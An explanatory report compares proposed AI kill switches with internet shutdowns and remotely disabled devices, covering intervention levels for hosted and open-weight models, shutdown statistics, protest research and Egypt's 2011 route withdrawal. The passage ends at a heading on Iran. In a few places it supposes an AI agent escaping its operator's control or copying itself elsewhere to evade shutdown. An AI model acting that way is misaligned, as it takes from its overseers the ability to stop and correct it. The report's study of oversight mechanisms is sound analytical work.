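# What internet shutdowns and remotely disabled devices show about centralized AI kill switches

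## What a kill switch is, and how a deployed AI model can be switched off

A kill switch is any means by which one party can quickly stop a system that others are using. Refineries and chemical plants have long had safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Governments can similarly cut off internet access, and lenders, manufacturers and software suppliers can disable cars, phones, tractors and online services. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed requiring kill switches for artificial intelligence, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

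### Capability and authority

The term "kill switch" covers both shutdown capability, the technical ability to stop a service or device, and shutdown authority, the legal right to use that ability or to order someone else to use it. Different parties often hold the two. For example, a landlord who keeps a building's fuse box in a locked basement has the capability to cut off a tenant's electricity, but in many places the law forbids it, even if the tenant owes months of rent. A judge has no key to the basement and must rely on someone else to carry out any order about the fuse box.

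AI has the same gap between the technical ability to switch something off and the legal authority to do so. An electric utility can disconnect a data centre from the grid, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully have this done quickly if an AI system escaped the control of the company running it. The reverse can also happen. A court might issue a valid order for a developer to stop a model, but copies already running on machines the developer does not control would keep running.

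### How a request reaches a model, and where someone can cut it

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers and which users reach over the internet. A user types a question into an app, or a company's program sends one through an API, the channel by which one piece of software calls another. The service first checks who is asking. Google, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service, and it checks users with the same identity system that protects a customer's other Google Cloud services, according to *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026).

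The next layer is software that sorts the traffic. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a simple example from a small academic system. Its gateway routes and meters requests but doesn't run any models itself. For each model, the gateway keeps a list of permitted users, a setting that makes the model public or private, and a limit on how many requests the model takes at once. An operator can shut out one person by removing their name from the list, or close the model to the public by setting it to private. In both cases, the model can stay loaded on its chips.

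The gateway passes the question to a serving engine, which runs the model and streams the answer back. *WarmServe* (2025) explains that large models take up so much memory that operators usually split the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across several chips, and that the engine processes many requests in one batch. Unplugging a chip can therefore interrupt people whose requests did not cause the problem. The chips are in a data centre, which needs electricity and a network connection.

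In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) use three terms to describe how an AI system can be interrupted. An intervention level is a layer at which someone could interrupt the system. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level, which may not be the company that developed the model. The intervention action is what the owner does, and it can be narrow or broad at every level. The table applies these terms to a hosted model. Its network and chip examples come from CSET, and most of the information about who the owners are at the lower levels comes from Colgan and colleagues.

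| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Suspend one user | Cut off a large business customer and everyone who uses its product | Provider, or a cloud company that sells access |
| Model | Limit how many requests it takes at once | Withdraw it for everyone | Provider |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Cloud company, network carriers, internet exchanges |
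| Chips and buildings | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator |
| Electricity grid | None: the whole site loses its supply | Disconnect the site | Utility or grid operator |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's internet address or restrict access to the API. If an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) has escaped its confines without the operator noticing, stopping it may require several broader cuts at once, and their owners have to coordinate. Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that whoever issues a shutdown order must first know where the incident originates, what the least disruptive action to halt it is, who owns that action, and how to verify that it worked. A graduated response consists of steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing a service,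 removing one function or suspending one account. Rasser (2026) argues for having such steps ready in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

Stopping an AI model is easy for someone who knows where it runs and controls the machines, but only some deployments meet those conditions. Specialists disagree about whether "switch" is the right word, though their views are compatible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that one big switch in a factory stops every machine, whereas for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it only requires unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

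More than one company may be able to switch off at least part of a hosted model's service. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A cloud company can presumably stop the traffic that runs through its own data centres, but only the developer can withdraw the model everywhere.

### An account suspension and a power cut

Banning an account, the narrowest action in the table, is routine. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or roughly 7,900 a day. The grounds include repeated violations of the company's usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location. A banned user can appeal through a form, and according to Anthropic's help page on appeals, the Safeguards team, which also enforces the policy, can then review the case. Few people seem to appeal.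 For the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 35,000 appeals and 690,000 bans, about one appeal for every twenty bans. That ratio doesn't show whether the bans were justified, since people with a good case may have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead. A mistaken ban harms one user and whoever depended on that user's work, and other customers notice nothing.

Cutting power to a data centre is very different because it can also disrupt unrelated businesses. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre there and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, and AWS then had to wait for permission to restore it. In CSET's terms, the local fire department was the intervention owner. AWS later confirmed that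 the strikes had hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Customers in both countries had trouble with rented computing power, file storage, databases and the AWS management console (The National, 2026). Structural and water damage contributed to these failures, so they do not measure the effect of a power cut alone, but they give an idea of how much unrelated business shares a few buildings.

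Cutting the power may also fail to stop the model. Data centres have backup generators, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept facilities running after they lost their grid connection. The firefighters in the Emirates were at the site and shut off the generators too, which a utility cannot do from its control room. Requests may also be rerouted to another data centre. Google's "global" connection to Claude sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity, which Larbi and Nardini present as protection against failures. A government that blacked out one data centre could take down the databases of local hospitals and shops while the model kept running on another continent. Colgan and colleagues make grid disconnection the last of six escalating steps because it is the least precise and costliest response.

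### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn and an open-weight model cannot be recalled

A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly because the weights stay on its servers, and users only send questions and receive answers. Once the provider's software stops accepting requests for that model, every user loses access at the same moment, wherever they live. After a US government order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its newest models for all users within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would stay available.

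An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without further contact with the developer. The developer can take down the download page and close its own hosted version, but this does not affect copies that people already have. The intervention owner of each copy is the person or firm whose machine it runs on. Even if a government outlawed the model, it would still have to find every copy to shut the model down completely.

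The size of such a copy affects how many people can run it. On the academic cluster, a small model in compressed form runs on a single chip, while the largest models that the operators keep loaded each fill a server with eight high-end chips. Relatively few private individuals own such a server, so many users of the largest open-weight models probably rent computers from cloud companies. An order to those companies could affect much of the use of these models, but not all of it. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could have trained it.

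A closed model that a customer runs on its own network falls between these two cases. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no technical ability or "kill switch" to stop them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk, a label intended to guard national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries. The government had not yet filed its response, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). But the claim fits how such installations generally work. The British industry group NEPIC explains that a supplier can disable software on a customer's premises only if it has remote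 access that the customer hasn't blocked. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't let a developer shut a model down unless the developer also controls the machines or keeps a working connection to them.

Nitzberg suggested to Hall that the switch could be built into data-centre chips, which would require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it failed to arrive. This could shut down even an open-weight model, if it ran on such chips. It would also let whoever sends the message shut down anything else running on them.

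### Six questions for every case

The cases in the following sections differ a great deal in technology and in law. The same six questions make them comparable.

1. Who can act? The answer has to cover capability and authority, since a different party may hold each.
2. On what trigger? If a rule names the trigger in advance, others can later check the decision against it.
3. Who else is hit? These are the people who share an account, a model, a network or a building with the target.
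4. How long does it last? Some orders carry an expiry date, a fixed time after which they lapse unless someone renews them. Others run until the holder of the power relents.
5. Who reviews it? It may be a court, a regulator, the same body that acted, or nobody, and the review may come before the cut or long after.
6. Did it achieve its aim? An answer requires a stated aim and some idea of what would have happened without the cut.

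Past uses of similar powers count as evidence because the record for AI is so short, and because much of what determines whether a kill switch does good or harm has little to do with the machine it turns off. Someone has to judge when to use it, possibly before all the facts are known, which is the difficulty Nitzberg raised with Hall: "there are people involved." Officials who cut off a region's internet and lenders who disable a borrower's car both have to make that judgement. They have their own interests, and they act on people who had no part in the decision. Their record can show whether such powers stay within their original purpose and how often review comes in time to help anyone.

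People already use such precedents in debates about AI. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues against a proposed American law by comparing it to a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government unlock private calls. One precedent chosen to support an existing conclusion is weak evidence. Asking the same questions of a range of cases is better, but the comparison with AI still has limits. Unlike a disabled tractor, an AI model might be able to copy itself elsewhere. Users who lose one model can also often switch to another within minutes, which few people can do when a government cuts off the only network in town.

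The record is also biased, because it consists almost entirely of switches that somebody used, and the disputed uses get the most study. Cases in which the holder of a switch should have used it and did not are much harder to find. Vermeer expects this failure to act from AI companies. Vermeer told Hall that even a company with a working switch has little incentive to use it, because a shutdown disrupts its operations and makes it lose ground to competitors.

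## The worldwide record of internet shutdowns: how many, why, and with what effect

An internet shutdown is an intentional disruption of internet or mobile communications for a population or place, usually ordered by a government. Governments have used this kill switch hundreds of times a year, so it offers far more evidence on the six questions than any other. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), written for the digital rights organization Access Now, reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since the count began in 2016. Access Now compiles the figures with the #KeepItOn coalition of more than 366 groups. The coalition campaigns to end shutdowns, so it is not a neutral source, but the method and data are public, and the Internet Society, a non-profit, keeps a second count for comparison.

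### What counts as one shutdown

Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* defines a shutdown as a disruption that lasts longer than an hour and that researchers can attribute to a specific actor and cause. It can be a complete cut, deliberate slowing (throttling), or the blocking of a platform on which people exchange messages, such as WhatsApp or Facebook. Blocking a news site doesn't count because news flows in one direction, and Access Now treats it as a different kind of censorship. Staff check each case by hand against official orders, news articles, first-hand accounts and technical measurements. They record who gave the order, what triggered it, what reason the government gave and whether it admitted the shutdown.

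Each entry in the count represents roughly one decision by someone in authority. A government that schedules cuts for a whole exam period gets one entry, however many mornings it switches the network off, while one that makes several snap decisions during a month of protests gets several. For example, Rosson and Anthonio list six exam-related shutdowns in Iraq in 2025, which consisted of 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan.

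This rule probably explains most of the large gap between the two trackers' counts of exam-related shutdowns in 2025. Access Now recorded 11 worldwide, while Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports 59. Iraq's disruptions alone would come to 52 if counted individually.

Access Now counts a block that lasts for years once per calendar year, because it reasons that leaders keep choosing to maintain it. A five-year block of one messaging app therefore adds five entries to the record, while a month of daily internet cuts for exams adds one.

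The definition is also wider than the everyday idea of a switch. It covers Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's power supply, which knocked out connections in several regions, and the 14 hours in January 2025 when TikTok was unavailable in the United States under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld. A missile strike requires neither legal authority over a network nor a control panel, so the conflict figures below are weaker evidence about kill switches than the figures for protests, elections and exams, where a government usually orders the shutdown and a telecommunications company carries it out. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* is stricter on some of these points. It leaves out outages caused by malicious activity, and it includes a blocked service only if the block is national and the service is among the country's ten most used.

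### How measurements detect a shutdown

Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. If a country's providers withdraw these announcements, the rest of the world has no route to the addresses, and public monitoring stations record the change within minutes. Researchers can also detect an outage by sending small test messages to many addresses in a region and counting the replies. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, can see when requests from a country drop sharply. Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, combines several of these signals.

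None of these methods detects a blocked app well, because the country's routes stay in place and its total traffic may barely change. To detect such blocks, the Open Observatory of Network Interference relies on volunteers inside the country, whose devices test whether particular services open. Very local cuts and subtle throttling are also hard to measure, especially on mobile networks, whose traffic is hard to locate geographically.

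Measurements can show when a connection failed and how badly, but the cause may remain in dispute. On 23 October 2025, during vote counting and widespread protests, much of Cameroon lost its internet connection for most of a day. Two network operators blamed a fault at the landing station of an undersea cable. Rosson and Anthonio count this as a shutdown, arguing that the quick recovery suggests tampering. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre cite it as an outage that is hard to classify. They also point to Kenya in 2024, where providers blamed undersea cables for a probably deliberate disruption during protests.

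To make such doubts visible, the Internet Society now sorts its entries into shutdowns acknowledged by a government or provider, shutdowns confirmed by measurements, and unconfirmed reports. Older cases are more often unconfirmed, partly because evidence disappears. For example, IODA's data from before 2022 is no longer available.

### The total for 2025 and its margin of error

Access Now has raised its total for 2024 since first publishing it. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) gave the total as 296 shutdowns in 54 countries. By the next annual report, in March 2026, Access Now had raised it to 304 in 55 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). The 2025 total of 313 is nine shutdowns higher, or about 3 per cent, and the revision alone added eight. The 2025 total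 may well rise too as new evidence comes in. Shutdowns are at or near a record level, but a change of a few per cent between two years could come from the counting rather than a real change in the number of shutdowns.

An earlier version of Access Now's *#KeepItOn Data Dashboard* drew on 1,754 shutdowns from 2016 to 2024, and the current version has 2,102 up to the end of 2025. Of the 348 additional shutdowns, 313 belong to 2025, so the team must have added about 35 to earlier years.

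The record probably misses more shutdowns than it wrongly includes. Myanmar had the most recorded shutdowns in 2025, with 95, and Access Now believes that hundreds of local shutdowns there in recent years have gone undocumented because the army has cracked down on the activists who would report them and damaged the networks where they could be detected. India came second with 65, its lowest total since 2017. It had long led the world, partly because its shutdowns are easier to count, since its authorities have to publish their orders and most governments don't. Country rankings therefore partly reflect how open each government is about its shutdowns.

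Myanmar and India together accounted for just over half of the total. Pakistan had 20 shutdowns, Russia 19, Iran 11 and Tanzania 8, and most of the other countries had one or two. Control was divided even within Myanmar, where the military government imposed 76 shutdowns and eight other parties imposed the remaining 19.

Shutdowns are still spreading to new countries. In 2025, seven places, including Albania, Panama and the United States, joined the list of countries with at least one shutdown since 2016, bringing the total to 100. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre tested whether governments might be copying their neighbours. For each year from 2020 to 2025, they took every country with no earlier shutdown in their data and checked whether a country across a land border had an active shutdown the year before. The chance of a first shutdown that year was 9.5 per cent if one had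 and about 1 per cent if none had. Neighbours also share wars, crises and types of government, and the analysis did not adjust for these, so the difference doesn't show that one government's shutdown leads to another's.

### Triggers, and the reasons governments give

| Trigger in 2025 | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
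| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School and university exams | 11 | 6 |

The figures in the table come from Rosson and Anthonio. Six of the election shutdowns also appear in the row for protests. At least a hundred more shutdowns had other triggers, such as communal violence and religious holidays.

*Internet Freedom Under Threat*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that authorities usually defend shutdowns as a way to maintain order or stop false information. Some of their reasons are easy to understand. A rumour that sets one religious community against another can bring out a mob before the police arrive, and a shutdown may slow the rumour. Russia claims that local cuts protect against drone attacks, which is somewhat plausible because a drone can use a mobile network to send video or receive commands. If someone leaks a university entrance exam on the morning it is held, honest candidates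 lose places to those who saw it. Armed groups resisting Myanmar's military government closed cafés that offered satellite internet, reportedly to stop leaks of information connected with the government's airstrikes. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another, arguing that the platform fuelled violence among children.

Other reasons that governments give fit the timing less well. Papua New Guinea's police minister shut down Facebook for two days in March 2025, citing misinformation and pornography, when the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case. Governments that cut connections during protests usually cite national security or public safety, but Rosson and Anthonio found that most of these protests were against the government or led by the opposition. This makes the stated reasons suspect but doesn't prove them false, because a protest against a government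 can also be dangerous.

Governments often don't explain their shutdowns. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns, though India was an exception because of its publication rule. Schneier on Security listed five countries with large shutdowns in the autumn of 2025 (Afghanistan, Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria), and only one of them gave an official justification or acknowledgement. When a government states no aim, courts and journalists have nothing to compare the result with.

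The Internet Society's longer data series shows how governments can come to use an emergency power for routine administration. It recorded 17 exam-related shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Over the same period, shutdowns that it could attribute only to a general "government action" fell from 119 to 22, though some of that fall may reflect better information about motives. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) also describes shutdowns as once rare and now routine. Some governments cut access for exams even though no lives are at risk and officials know the dates months ahead, which gives them time to find another solution.

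### How long shutdowns last

Most shutdowns are short. Of those that the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre recorded from 2019 to 2025, 70.8 per cent lasted a day or less and 95.4 per cent ended within 30 days. National shutdowns are especially brief, with 83.1 per cent ending within a day, presumably because a government that disconnects the whole country also disconnects its own banks, offices and supporters. These percentages are high partly because of how shutdowns are counted, since exam cuts of a few hours on ten mornings can count as ten shutdowns.

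A few shutdowns last for years. Ethiopia's Tigray region was cut off for about 819 days during the civil war. India restricted the internet in Jammu and Kashmir for more than 550 days after revoking the region's autonomy in August 2019, the longest shutdown recorded in a democracy. Fourteen of the 20 longest cases were regional, nearly all linked to armed conflict or severe instability. Blocks on particular services that are still in force have lasted a median of more than 900 days so far. These narrower measures tend to last longest because a full blackout hurts almost everyone, including the people who ordered it, whereas a government can tolerate a block on one foreign app indefinitely.

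Seventy-five of the 313 shutdowns in 2025, in 33 countries, were still in force when the year ended. Many have no announced end date, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns increase every year. On Annobón, an island province of Equatorial Guinea, residents have had no normal internet access since July 2024, when the government cracked down on protesters. Some travel abroad to get online.

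CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* reports that damaged equipment, weak service and continuing controls can also keep people offline after officials announce that a shutdown is over. In the Yemeni governorate of Al Hudaydah, Houthi forces sabotaged fibre-optic cables during an offensive in September 2020, and the affected districts stayed disconnected for 523 days, long after the offensive.

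Access Now publishes its annual totals the following spring, so there is no comparable count for 2026 yet. Iran shut down the internet across the whole country on 8 January 2026, at first in response to protests. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) calls this the longest nationwide shutdown its annual survey of internet freedom has recorded. The longest national shutdown in the Internet Society's data through the end of 2025 lasted 102 days. Uganda also cut internet access during its elections in January 2026.

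### Whether shutdowns calm protests

Governments that cut the internet during unrest expect this to make organizing harder, and some research supports them. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, 2020) examines the Russian protests of 2011 and 2012. It compares cities where the social network VK spread early, because its founder's fellow students happened to come from there, with cities where it did not. A 10 per cent increase in the number of VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. *Liberation Technology* (Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei, 2020) finds that mobile coverage in Africa increased protest during economic downturns. Because phone companies build first in richer places, the study separates the effect of coverage from that of wealth by using data on lightning,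 which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

But these studies compare places that had gained more or less access over several years. A sudden cut is different, because people who already have grievances and contacts notice it and react. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) examines the most famous example. On 28 January 2011, the fourth day of mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut internet and mobile phone service. Hassanpour treated the cut as a quasi-experiment, comparing where people protested before and after it. Protests in Cairo had centred on Tahrir Square, but after the cut they spread to many more places.

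Hassanpour suggests that the shutdown encouraged protest by alerting people who had ignored the protests, sending them into the streets to find news and relatives, and forcing organizers to work locally and face to face. A mathematical model shows another possible mechanism. In the model, each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. When everyone is directly connected to everyone else, the cautious majority can hold back the few who are willing to go first. Splitting the network into small groups leaves some in which the bold have more influence, and protest can start there.

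Protest in Egypt would probably have grown and spread on the 28th even with the phones working, because it was a Friday and activists had already called for mass demonstrations after midday prayers. This weakens the Egyptian evidence, since there is no comparable case without a shutdown to show how much protest would have grown anyway.

Jan Rydzak's 2019 paper *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* used many more cases, all from India, where local shutdowns are common enough to compare day by day with records of protest. Violent protest tended to increase under a shutdown, while the effects on peaceful protest were inconsistent. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes much more coordination than a riot, because people have to know the time, the route and what to do if the police arrive. A shutdown meant to prevent violence could thus remove the means of organizing a peaceful alternative. *Dissent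 Does Not Die in Darkness*, a 2020 paper by Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo, found that shutdowns did not consistently dampen protest in African countries, and that in a number of cases people kept protesting through them.

All of these studies are hard to interpret because governments shut down the internet when they expect trouble. Violence may be higher on those days because officials predicted it correctly, rather than because the shutdown caused it. Daily comparisons reduce this problem but can't remove it, because officials may have police intelligence that no dataset contains. The records of protest are uncertain too. During a shutdown, journalists may miss a small peaceful gathering but still hear about a riot, which would make protest look more violent than it was. A shutdown that prevented a protest could also leave no trace in the records.

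The studies therefore don't prove that shutdowns cause violence, but they are evidence against the claim that shutdowns reliably restore order. After so many shutdowns, that effect should be visible somewhere. An official who wants to cut off a city to restore order has little evidence to offer a judge.

Nepal's government made its own position worse by blocking social media. On 4 September 2025, it banned 26 platforms that had not complied with new registration rules. The ban set off mass protests, which soon turned to corruption and the economy. Security forces used lethal force, and more than 75 people were reportedly killed. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. People were already angry about corruption, but Rosson and Anthonio say the ban prompted them to protest.

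### Shutdowns in war, at borders and during exams

In war, a shutdown may do harm by working as intended. Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compares daily internet connectivity in Syria with records of killings by government forces. The government killed significantly more people during outages, especially in areas where its troops were fighting armed opponents, which suggests it used outages in its offensives to disrupt the other side's communications. Gohdes also tested whether outages helped conceal killings, using the overlap between several groups' lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths all of them missed. If two independent lists share most of their names, few deaths are likely to be missing from both. She found no sign that a larger share of killings went undocumented during outages.

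That result seems to conflict with a central claim of the #KeepItOn campaign. Rosson and Anthonio counted 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with grave human rights abuses, and they describe many of them as cover for atrocities. The result and the claim could both be right, since Syria had an unusually dense network of people documenting deaths, and a remote village in Myanmar may have nobody to do so. A Tanzanian activist told Access Now that people recorded killings during the five-day blackout of October 2025 and published the evidence later. That shutdown only delayed the information, but a delay can be enough to keep help away while the killing goes on.

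Civilians suffer much of the harm either way. After a strong earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, continuing shutdowns hampered rescue work in at least 67 townships. When the authorities cut off internet access in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, during a rebel offensive, a United Nations official reported that the humanitarian response was severely hindered.

Thailand's attempt to stop online fraud shows how badly a broad cut can miss its target. The Thai authorities twice ordered internet, telephone and electricity services cut to places just across the border in Myanmar, where criminals ran large scam centres. The scam centres had the money and motive to get round the cuts, so they switched to satellite internet and their own generators. They also sold electricity at a steep markup to local residents, who lacked the same money and motive.

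The case for exam shutdowns should be the easiest to test, because the aim is clear and the cuts recur every year. A ministry could compare suspicious results in districts with and without a cut. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre instead argue that candidates can cheat without the internet, by taking an ordinary phone call through a hidden earpiece or by using Bluetooth. That is a good reason to doubt that shutdowns end cheating, but it doesn't show that they fail to reduce it, since an earpiece helps one candidate while a leaked paper on a messaging app can reach thousands. Even a large reduction would have to justify disconnecting hospitals, shops and everyone else for the morning. Algeria and Jordan now use a more targeted measure, blocking messaging apps during exams and leaving the rest of the internet on.

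### What a shutdown costs

The economic cost of a shutdown is the difference between what an economy produced and what it would have produced with the internet on. Nobody can observe the second amount, so analysts estimate the cost by multiplying the length of the shutdown, the number of people or share of the economy affected, and an assumed loss per day. *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity*, a 2016 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for Facebook, provides widely used estimates of the daily loss per 10 million people. They are $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in one with medium connectivity and $0.6 million in one with low connectivity.

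Tanzania's five-day national shutdown in October 2025 shows how much the estimated loss depends on which connectivity category a country is placed in. Tanzania has about 70 million people. At the low-connectivity rate of $0.6 million a day per 10 million people, the loss is 7 × $0.6 million × 5 days, or $21 million. At the medium rate, it is $231 million, eleven times as much. Both rates are also ten years old and may not apply in a country where people now pay for everyday goods by phone.

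Estimates differ for other reasons too. Some sales are only postponed, so a shop that makes them up the following week loses less than a daily rate implies. Multiplying a daily loss by the whole population overstates the damage from a platform block, because many people get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Curfews and fighting also depress business, and they often accompany shutdowns. Tanzania had both a curfew and a power cut during its blackout, so a formula that attributes all the lost output to the missing internet will give too high a figure. Other omissions make estimates too low. A model that counts only the digital economy leaves out a farmer who can't call a buyer, and few models include investors who stay away because they expect another shutdown.

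Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 internet disruptions in 19 countries cost $2.4 billion in the twelve months to June 2016 (*Internet Shutdowns Cost Countries $2.4 Billion Last Year*, 2016). Vodafone puts the global cost for 2025 at nearly $20 billion, "based on modelling of major shutdown events". Part of the increase must be real, since there are more shutdowns and more of the economy is online. But the two totals cover different sets of events, and Vodafone's announcement doesn't explain its model, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a growth rate. Vodafone's total comes to about $25 for each of the 800 million people it counts as affected, which would be about a week's income for someone earning a few dollars a day.

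### The view of a company that receives the orders

Vodafone, which runs mobile networks in Europe and Africa, published its study *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World* in September 2026. The company can shut down its networks but has little freedom to decide whether to do so. According to Vodafone's *Network shutdowns* page, the company's operating licences require it to carry out shutdown orders that comply with local law. A senior lawyer at the local company checks whether each order is legal and binding. Vodafone reads orders as narrowly as the law allows and asks officials to clarify or change those that seem too broad. These checks can limit a careless order, but a government that controls both the law and the licence can usually make the company comply.

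According to Vodafone, total hours of full blackout were 47 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024, and hours of blocks on single social media platforms were 66 per cent higher. Access Now's count of shutdowns rose by only 3 per cent. If both sets of figures are roughly right, governments cut people off about as often as the year before, but for much longer.

Vodafone concludes that governments frequently overstate the security case for shutdowns, which can themselves do harm by blocking emergency calls, making cyberattacks harder to monitor and letting rumours spread. It finds little evidence that shutdowns achieve their aims. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it loses revenue and customers' trust whenever its network is shut down. But it also has reason to restrain its criticism, because the governments it criticizes issue its licences. Academic researchers,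 who don't share Vodafone's commercial interest, reach the same view of the evidence on protest.

Vodafone accepts that a narrow, temporary restriction may be justified in exceptional circumstances, though Joakim Reiter, its chief external and corporate affairs officer, calls blanket shutdowns "never proportionate". Access Now considers no shutdown acceptable. Vodafone's conditions closely follow the three-part test of human rights law, under which a restriction must be based on law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Before ordering a shutdown, a government would have to produce solid evidence of a specific and credible threat and show that no milder measure would work and that the benefits outweigh the harm. Officials would have to put every order in writing and review it regularly, an independent body would oversee them, and those affected could go to court.

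The proposal would also require governments to report publicly on whether each shutdown worked. Few do so now, which is one reason researchers have had to infer the effects from counts of protests and lists of the dead.

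## Egypt and Iran: how a country is cut off

To disconnect a whole country, a government has to stop traffic on every network that crosses its border. Egypt's government did this in 2011 through the country's internet providers. Iran's government has spent more than a decade preparing to do it at a central gateway, which lets it decide who stays connected.

### Egypt, January 2011

A country's networks stay reachable from abroad because they announce routes to their addresses. An engineer can withdraw a route by changing a router's settings, without cutting a cable. The router sends its neighbours a short cancellation message, and routers around the world then delete the route. A computer in Cairo may still be running normally, but foreign web pages don't load because replies from abroad can't reach it.

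The withdrawals began late on 27 January UTC, just after midnight in Cairo and hours before the mass demonstrations planned for the 28th. The block containing the government's own portal disappeared at 22:28 UTC (CircleID, 2011). At 22:34, the monitoring company Renesys recorded the almost simultaneous withdrawal of about 3,500 routes (quoted in LWN, *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, 2011). Renesys's own account, also titled *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), concluded that the government appeared to have ordered providers to shut down their international connections. Banks, schools, embassies and government offices that relied on the four largest providers went offline. Traffic between Europe and Asia on cables through Egypt seemed unaffected, since it doesn't depend on routes to Egyptian addresses.

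The results differed between providers. The American University in Cairo still announced 14 of its 28 routes, an Egyptian government information centre announced none of its 25, and a provider called Noor Data Networks seemed unaffected, with 83 routes still announced. CircleID's list of surviving routes adds up to 288, or between 7 and 8 per cent of the total if the 3,500 routes Renesys counted are the rest. The share of people who stayed online may be different, because some address blocks hold far more users than others. A single central switch would probably have produced a more uniform result. The pattern fits several companies each carrying out an order on their own equipment, though the shutdowns were close enough in time that someone could have cut part of the traffic at a shared facility.

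Noor lasted four more days. Eubanks (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, reported to a mailing list for network engineers that on 31 January its routes disappeared too, and the Egyptian stock exchange's website became unreachable. O'Brien (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, wrote on the same list that Noor's support staff told customers in Cairo that "technical problems" would take a few hours to fix. The shutdown also disabled addresses in Egypt's Arabic-script national domain, which officials may not have intended. Eubanks noted that these addresses had stopped working on the 27th because the telecommunications regulator ran the domain from inside Egypt.

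*Connectivity status for Egypt* (Cowie, 2011) confirms that routes began to return at 09:29 UTC on 2 February. Within two hours, networks were announcing about 2,500 address blocks again. Recovery was fast because the equipment was intact and engineers only had to repeat the announcements.

The shutdown had lasted about five and a half days. At the daily rates that Deloitte published in 2016, a cut of that length for about 80 million people would cost between $26 million and $290 million, depending on how connected one thinks Egypt was. The upper figure is probably too high for 2011, when less of the economy was online, and neither figure includes the loss of mobile phone service. Part of the cost arose because withdrawing a route disconnects everyone in the address block, so a government can't spare a bank that shares a block with protesters.

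### What Iran built in advance

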